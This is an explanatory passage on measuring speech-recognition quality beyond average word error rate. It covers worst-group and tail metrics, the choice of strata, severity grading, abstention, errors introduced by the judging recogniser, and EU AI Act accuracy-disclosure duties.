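The lightest pruning slightly improved the overall WER, but the worst group's WER rose. Under the heaviest pruning, the recogniser got half of Black speakers' words wrong, and the gap was much larger than at the start. The ratio was slightly lower, however, so a developer who published only the ratio could claim that pruning had made recognition fairer. If only one of the three measures is published, the worst group's WER is the safest, because the gap and the ratio can both improve when the best group's WER rises.

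Another ratio divides a stratum's share of the errors by its share of the data. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) used it on two systems that inflect Japanese verbs. Both were about 98% accurate, but their errors clustered in rare verb classes. In the medical dictation example, names account for 15.2% of the errors and 2% of the words, which gives a ratio of 7.6. This ratio can also mislead. If the error rate fell from 2.5% to 1.25% on common words and from 22% to 18% on names, the ratio would rise to about 11, although the recogniser had improved on both.

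The error rate measured for the worst stratum tends to be too high, because it is the maximum of many uncertain figures. Suppose a test has 20 strata of 100 words each, and the recogniser's true error rate is 10% in every one. By chance, the worst stratum will typically show an error rate of about 16%. A supplier with more strata will therefore tend to report a worse result than a competitor with fewer, even if their systems are equally good. A fair comparison requires the same strata and similar sample sizes.

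### Why the strata must be fixed before the test

A supplier that chooses its strata after seeing the results can hide a weakness without reporting any incorrect figures. In the example, it could combine the 2,000 names with 10,000 moderately common words under the heading "less frequent vocabulary". If the error rate on the added words was 2.5%, the new stratum's rate would be 5.75%, compared with 22% for the names alone.

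A critic who wants to discredit a system can manipulate the strata too, by testing many and publishing only those that look significantly different. Splitting the data by 12 accents, five age groups, both sexes and three recording conditions gives 360 strata. Comparing each with the overall rate at the usual 5% significance level will flag about 18 as different, even if the recogniser's true error rate is the same in every stratum. A correction for multiple comparisons, such as the Holm method used in the dictation study, removes most of these false alarms but also makes real differences in small strata harder to detect.

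*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) examined Fair-Speech, the collection of recordings that the pruning study used. It found that error rates differed between adjacent age groups among middle-aged adults for no plausible reason, and it attributed such results to too few speakers in some groups.

The best protection is to write down the strata, the measures and the minimum number of speakers before running the test. The pruning study fixed its three measures in advance. Evaluators should still look for unexpected failures, but should label these findings exploratory and repeat the test on new recordings before treating them as established.

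### The worst utterances

Strata can reveal only failures of a kind that somebody has named. Measures based on the worst utterances do not need names. To calculate the mean error rate of the worst 5%, the evaluator sorts all utterances by error rate, takes the worst k = 0.05 × n of them and averages their rates:

(1/k) × (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_k)

Banks apply the same measure to financial losses and call it conditional value-at-risk. Holland and Tanabe list it among the alternatives to average loss in machine learning and point out that the average is only one property of the loss distribution.

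In the example, the worst 5% is 250 utterances. The recogniser loses 40 of them entirely (800 errors) and gets an average of five words wrong in each of the other 210 (1,050 errors). Their mean WER is therefore 1,850 errors in 5,000 words, or 37%. These 250 utterances contain almost two thirds of all errors, and the WER of the remaining 4,750 is only 1.1%.

The mean error rate of the worst 5% of utterances needs a baseline, because some utterances will always be worse than others. If the same 2,898 errors fell on words at random, that rate would be about 12%. The observed rate is 37%, which indicates that the errors are concentrated.

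Very short utterances and transcription loops can distort the mean error rate of the worst 250 utterances. One wrong word in a one-word utterance gives an error rate of 100%. A recogniser that gets into a loop and adds 1,000 words to a 20-word utterance has an error rate of 5,000% on that utterance, which would add 20 percentage points to the mean. Such loops do occur. Alsayegh and Masood found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's transcripts of severely dysarthric speech were close to normal in median length, but the model wrote far too much on a minority of utterances, mainly those of the most severely affected speaker. Evaluators can cap each utterance's error rate at 100% and count loops separately.

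Evaluators can apply the same idea to groups of recordings. *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR* (2026) gives these figures for a small version of Whisper on Common Voice, which consists of recordings by volunteers, and LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobooks:

| | Common Voice | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WER of the groups | 7.89% | 5.01% |
| Median | 6.42% | 4.45% |
| 90th percentile | 15.28% | 8.43% |
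| 99th percentile | 31.58% | 13.85% |
| Share of groups with a WER above 20% | 4.4% | 0.3% |

The mean is about 1.6 times as high on Common Voice, but the share of groups with a WER above 20% is about 15 times as high. VoxPopuli, the third collection in the study, had a higher mean than Common Voice but fewer extremely difficult groups, so ranking the two by mean alone would give the wrong order for anyone worried about the worst cases.

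### Utterances lost entirely

The share of lost utterances is easier to understand than a mean over the worst 5%, but it depends on a threshold, which should be chosen for a practical reason. Mansoor and colleagues call a message failed if its WER is at least 50%, because the user would have to retype half of it, and lost if it is at least 90%. A separate rule counts stretches of five or more missing words in a row, which catches a sentence dropped from a long and otherwise accurate message.

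In the dictation study, these counts picked out the four systems that lost whole whispered messages.

A count of failed messages hides differences between messages on the same side of the threshold. A recogniser that gets 45% of the words wrong in every message has no failed messages under the 50% rule. Reports should therefore give both the count and WER.

### Severity and the French benchmark

A severity-weighted error rate gives each level of severity j a weight w_j, multiplies it by the number of errors x_j at that level, and divides by the number of words N:

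Σ w_j × x_j / N

In the example, a grader leaves out the 40 lost utterances because grading their words one by one would make no sense. The grader sorts the other 2,098 errors into 1,500 harmless ones, 450 that the reader can resolve with some effort, and 148 serious ones. With weights of 0, 1 and 10, the score is 19.3 per 1,000 words, and serious errors make up 77% of it. If serious errors had a weight of 3 instead, they would make up about half. Since no weight is correct for everybody, the report should give the number of errors at each level so that readers can apply their own weights.

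The report should also break down serious errors by stratum. Suppose that 41 of the 148 serious errors are on common words, 100 on names and seven on drug names, giving rates of 0.04%, 5% and 7%. Drug names then have the highest rate of serious errors, even though names have the highest error rate overall. However, seven errors are too few to be sure that the serious error rate is higher for drug names than for names.

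In *Assessing ASR Model Quality on Disordered Speech using BERTScore* (2022), speech-language pathologists graded 3,473 recognition errors from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that the listener would lose the meaning or get a drastically different one. Clinicians later used a similar scale for the medical transcripts in the study by Ellis and colleagues.

Tholly, Wottawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark of French ASR Systems Based on Error Severity*, asked instead what a reader can work out from the transcript alone. They ran ten recognisers on four French television broadcasts, and a linguist sorted every error on a noun, verb, adjective or adverb into one of four classes:

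- **Lexical:** the reader recognises the word without context, such as "gorila" for "gorilla".
- **Grammatical:** the word is clear but has the wrong ending.
- **Contextual:** the reader needs the rest of the sentence to work out the word.
- **Failure:** the reader cannot recover the word, or does not notice the error.

One failure turned France's stability programme into its stability "problem".

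The table shows four of the ten systems. WER covers a larger set of broadcasts, and the other two columns give shares of the words the linguist checked.

| System | WER | All graded errors | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi with rescoring | 13.21% | 5.4% | 3.2% |
| Kaldi without rescoring | 15.43% | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| SpeechBrain, pre-trained on 7,000 hours of French | 16.56% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| SpeechBrain, without pre-training | 30.94% | 23.4% | 14.0% |

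Kaldi with rescoring had the lowest WER, but the pre-trained SpeechBrain system had fewer failures. Failures made up 59% of the errors from Kaldi with rescoring, compared with 31% for the SpeechBrain system. Kaldi is an older type of recogniser that relies on a separate language model, and rescoring adds a second one. Language models favour real words in likely sequences, which probably explains why Kaldi made few spelling errors and why a larger share of its errors were failures.

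The reversal is weak evidence, however. The linguist checked about 1,000 words per system and found about 32 failures in one and 22 in the other, a gap of 1.0 point. Tholly and colleagues estimate that a difference of less than about 1.7 points could be due to chance. Only one person graded the errors, and the speech was clear and came mostly from professional speakers. The method also leaves out grammatical words, so confusing the French words for "to" and "from" would not count as an error. The system with by far the highest WER also had by far the most failures, so WER still separated very good systems from very bad ones.

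### Letting the system decline

A recogniser can decline to transcribe an utterance when its confidence is low and ask the user to repeat it. The report should then give both the share of inputs the system declines and the error rate on the rest. By varying the confidence threshold, an evaluator can plot the error rate against the share declined.

In the example, WER is 2.9% if the recogniser transcribes every utterance, 2.0% if it declines 5% of them and 1.6% if it declines 10%. Declining utterances at random would leave WER at 2.9%, while declining exactly the worst 5% would reduce it to 1.1%. The recogniser's confidence score is therefore useful but misses many bad transcripts, including 20 of the 40 lost utterances at the 5% setting.

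Only a refusal that the user can see should count as declining. A recogniser that silently drops a whispered sentence has made an error, even if its developers intended the speech detector to discard doubtful audio.

The overall refusal rate can also hide a concentrated failure. Suppose 60 of the 5,000 utterances come from people with dysarthria and the system declines 50 of them. This adds only one percentage point to the overall refusal rate and improves the WER, but the system has become almost useless for those people. The report should therefore also give the refusal rate for each stratum.

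A single accuracy score for a language model counts a refusal and a plausible wrong answer as equally bad. Zhao cites a comparison of three model families that counted correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Models trained to follow instructions were more often correct, but they refused less often and gave more plausible wrong answers, some of which human readers overlooked.

### When the judge fails on the same inputs

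All of these figures depend on a judge, which can fail on the same rare words as the system.

For example, researchers usually test speech synthesisers with a speech recogniser. The synthesiser reads a text aloud, the recogniser transcribes the audio, and a program compares the transcript with the text. If "Phoebe" comes back as "fuby", either system may have made the error. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin and colleagues distinguished the two sources of error by also giving the recognisers human recordings of the same sentences.

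Two synthesisers, F5-TTS and Kokoro, read 500 sentences from audiobooks, in eight and four versions respectively. F5-TTS also read 161 sentences from FLEURS, a collection with more names and numbers. OWSM acted as the usual judge, and Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 checked its decisions. The researchers then counted the synthesisers' errors in three ways:

1. **OWSM alone.** A word is an error if OWSM does not hear it in any synthetic version.
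2. **OWSM with discarding.** The same, but the count ignores words that OWSM also misses in the human recording.
3. **Three recognisers.** A word is an error if at least one recogniser hears it in the human recording and none hears it in any synthetic version.

| Method | F5-TTS, audiobooks | Kokoro, audiobooks | F5-TTS, FLEURS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWSM alone | 0.63% | 0.72% | 1.52% |
| OWSM with discarding | 0.30% | 0.36% | 0.66% |
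| Three recognisers | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.46% |

About two thirds of the apparent errors disappeared when all three recognisers were used to check the audio. Part of that drop is automatic, because three recognisers have three times as many chances to get a word right. When the researchers counted only the version OWSM transcribed best, as in a system that picks its best attempt, the drop was 46% for F5-TTS and 60% for Kokoro on the audiobook sentences. OWSM therefore caused a large share of the apparent errors, though the exact share depends on the method.

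Very rare words remained the hardest. F5-TTS's error rate on them fell from 10.1% to 3.4% and Kokoro's from 13.4% to 4.7%, while both systems had error rates close to zero on common words. The concentrated failure was real, though the usual test exaggerated it two- to three-fold.

Discarding the words that the judging recogniser gets wrong in human speech removes the words on which the synthesisers fail most often, even though the totals stay close to those from three recognisers. Among the audiobook words that OWSM missed in human speech, the other two recognisers found synthesis errors in 3.9% for F5-TTS and 4.9% for Kokoro, compared with 0.2% among the words that OWSM recognised. Discarding also keeps false errors. Whisper or wav2vec could check 30 of the remaining errors for F5-TTS and 36 for Kokoro, and they recognised the word correctly in 16 and 23 of these cases, respectively.

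Two words from the test show both problems. OWSM transcribed "Tessa" correctly in the human recording but wrote "tess" for the synthetic versions, so discarding left it in the error count, although the other two recognisers transcribed it correctly. OWSM missed "Veolan" in the human recording, so discarding removed it from the count, although no recogniser transcribed it correctly in any synthetic version.

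The study does not yet include a listening test, and the three recognisers may share weaknesses. For 21.6% of the very rare audiobook words, no recogniser transcribed the word correctly even from human speech, so the method gives no error rate for those words. Nearly half of the 64 remaining errors may be spelling variants, such as "Bessie" for "Bessy". The method may also miss real mispronunciations, because a recogniser can infer the right word from context.

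Borodin and colleagues recommend publishing the recogniser's error rate on human speech, broken down by word frequency, and having other recognisers or human listeners check disputed rare words. Zhao adds that agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share, so experts should audit a sample from each important stratum. A report should also state how many inputs the judge could not assess, because leaving them out would lower the reported error rates for the hardest strata.

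### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will oblige some suppliers to declare accuracy figures. It applies these duties to "high-risk" systems, which must come with instructions for use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires the instructions to include:

- the level of accuracy that users can expect and for which the provider has tested the system, with the metrics used;
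- any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy;
- "when appropriate", the system's performance for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page likewise requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions, and accuracy must be "appropriate" and consistent throughout the system's life. The article specifies no metric or minimum and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act does not clearly define these terms.

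Most dictation programs will probably fall outside these rules, because the Act classifies systems by their use. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of high-risk areas, so a system that transcribes and scores job interviews could be covered. Under the amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the duties apply to these areas from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For aviation, lawmakers only have to take the requirements into account when they write that sector's own rules.

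An average alone, such as "WER 2.9%", could satisfy Article 15 because it gives a level and a metric, but it would usually not satisfy Article 13. A provider that knows its recogniser gets 22% of names wrong, or loses whispered messages, knows of circumstances that affect accuracy and has to disclose them. Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports this reading. Under it, providers should keep this information "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements" (quoted from *Recital 74*, a reprint by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

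The text still gives providers much discretion. A provider could write "accuracy may be lower for proper names" without giving a figure, or argue that results by group are not "appropriate" for its product. Providers also have little incentive to look for weaknesses they would then have to disclose, although the word "foreseeable" should prevent them from claiming they didn't know about well-known problems such as accents and noise. The Commission is to issue guidelines on how to apply these articles, and requiring error rates for each stratum, with counts and intervals, would close most of these gaps.

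### Cost, instability and the loss of a single ranking

Detailed reports take more work, but good sampling limits how much. To estimate an error rate of about 10% on drug names to within two percentage points, a tester needs about 860 drug names. Ordinary dictation with one drug name per 1,000 words would have to be 860,000 words long to contain that many. Recording 860 short sentences that each contain a drug name takes little more than an hour of audio, plus the effort of finding enough speakers. At half a minute per error, grading the severity of all 2,098 errors in the example would take more than 17 hours. Grading all the errors on names and drugs and a random 400 of the others would take about seven hours.

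Small strata also give unstable results. If a system makes ten errors on 100 drug names and next year's version makes six, the supplier will want to advertise a 40% improvement, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Omitting such figures, as some evaluators prefer, hides the weakness completely. Reporting "10 of 100, interval 5.5 to 17.4%" shows readers both the possible weakness and how uncertain the estimate is.

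Suppliers can make a single average look better by choosing the test set, the reference text and the way of averaging. A long report is even easier to abuse, because with 20 figures to choose from they can nearly always find one on which they beat their competitors. Requiring suppliers to publish every item on a fixed form reduces this risk, as does publishing a record for each utterance. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* suggests keeping the reference text, the transcript, the error counts, the duration, the subject area and an identifier for the recorder. Others can then calculate error rates for groups that the supplier did not choose, although privacy rules may prevent publication of real calls or consultations.

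Reporting error rates by stratum doesn't give a single ranking, which is a drawback for buyers who have no time to study a table and for researchers who need to know whether a change has helped. Suppose a competitor's recogniser gets 3.0% of common words and 12% of names wrong, and matches the recogniser in the example on drug names. Its overall WER on the test is 3.2%, so it ranks below the example recogniser, at 2.9%. Leaving drug names aside, the two tie when names make up about 4.8% of the words. The example recogniser is better for texts with fewer names than that, and the competitor is better for referral letters full of the names of patients, doctors and hospitals. A buyer who knows its own operational profile can still get a single ranking by weighting the stratum rates to match that profile.
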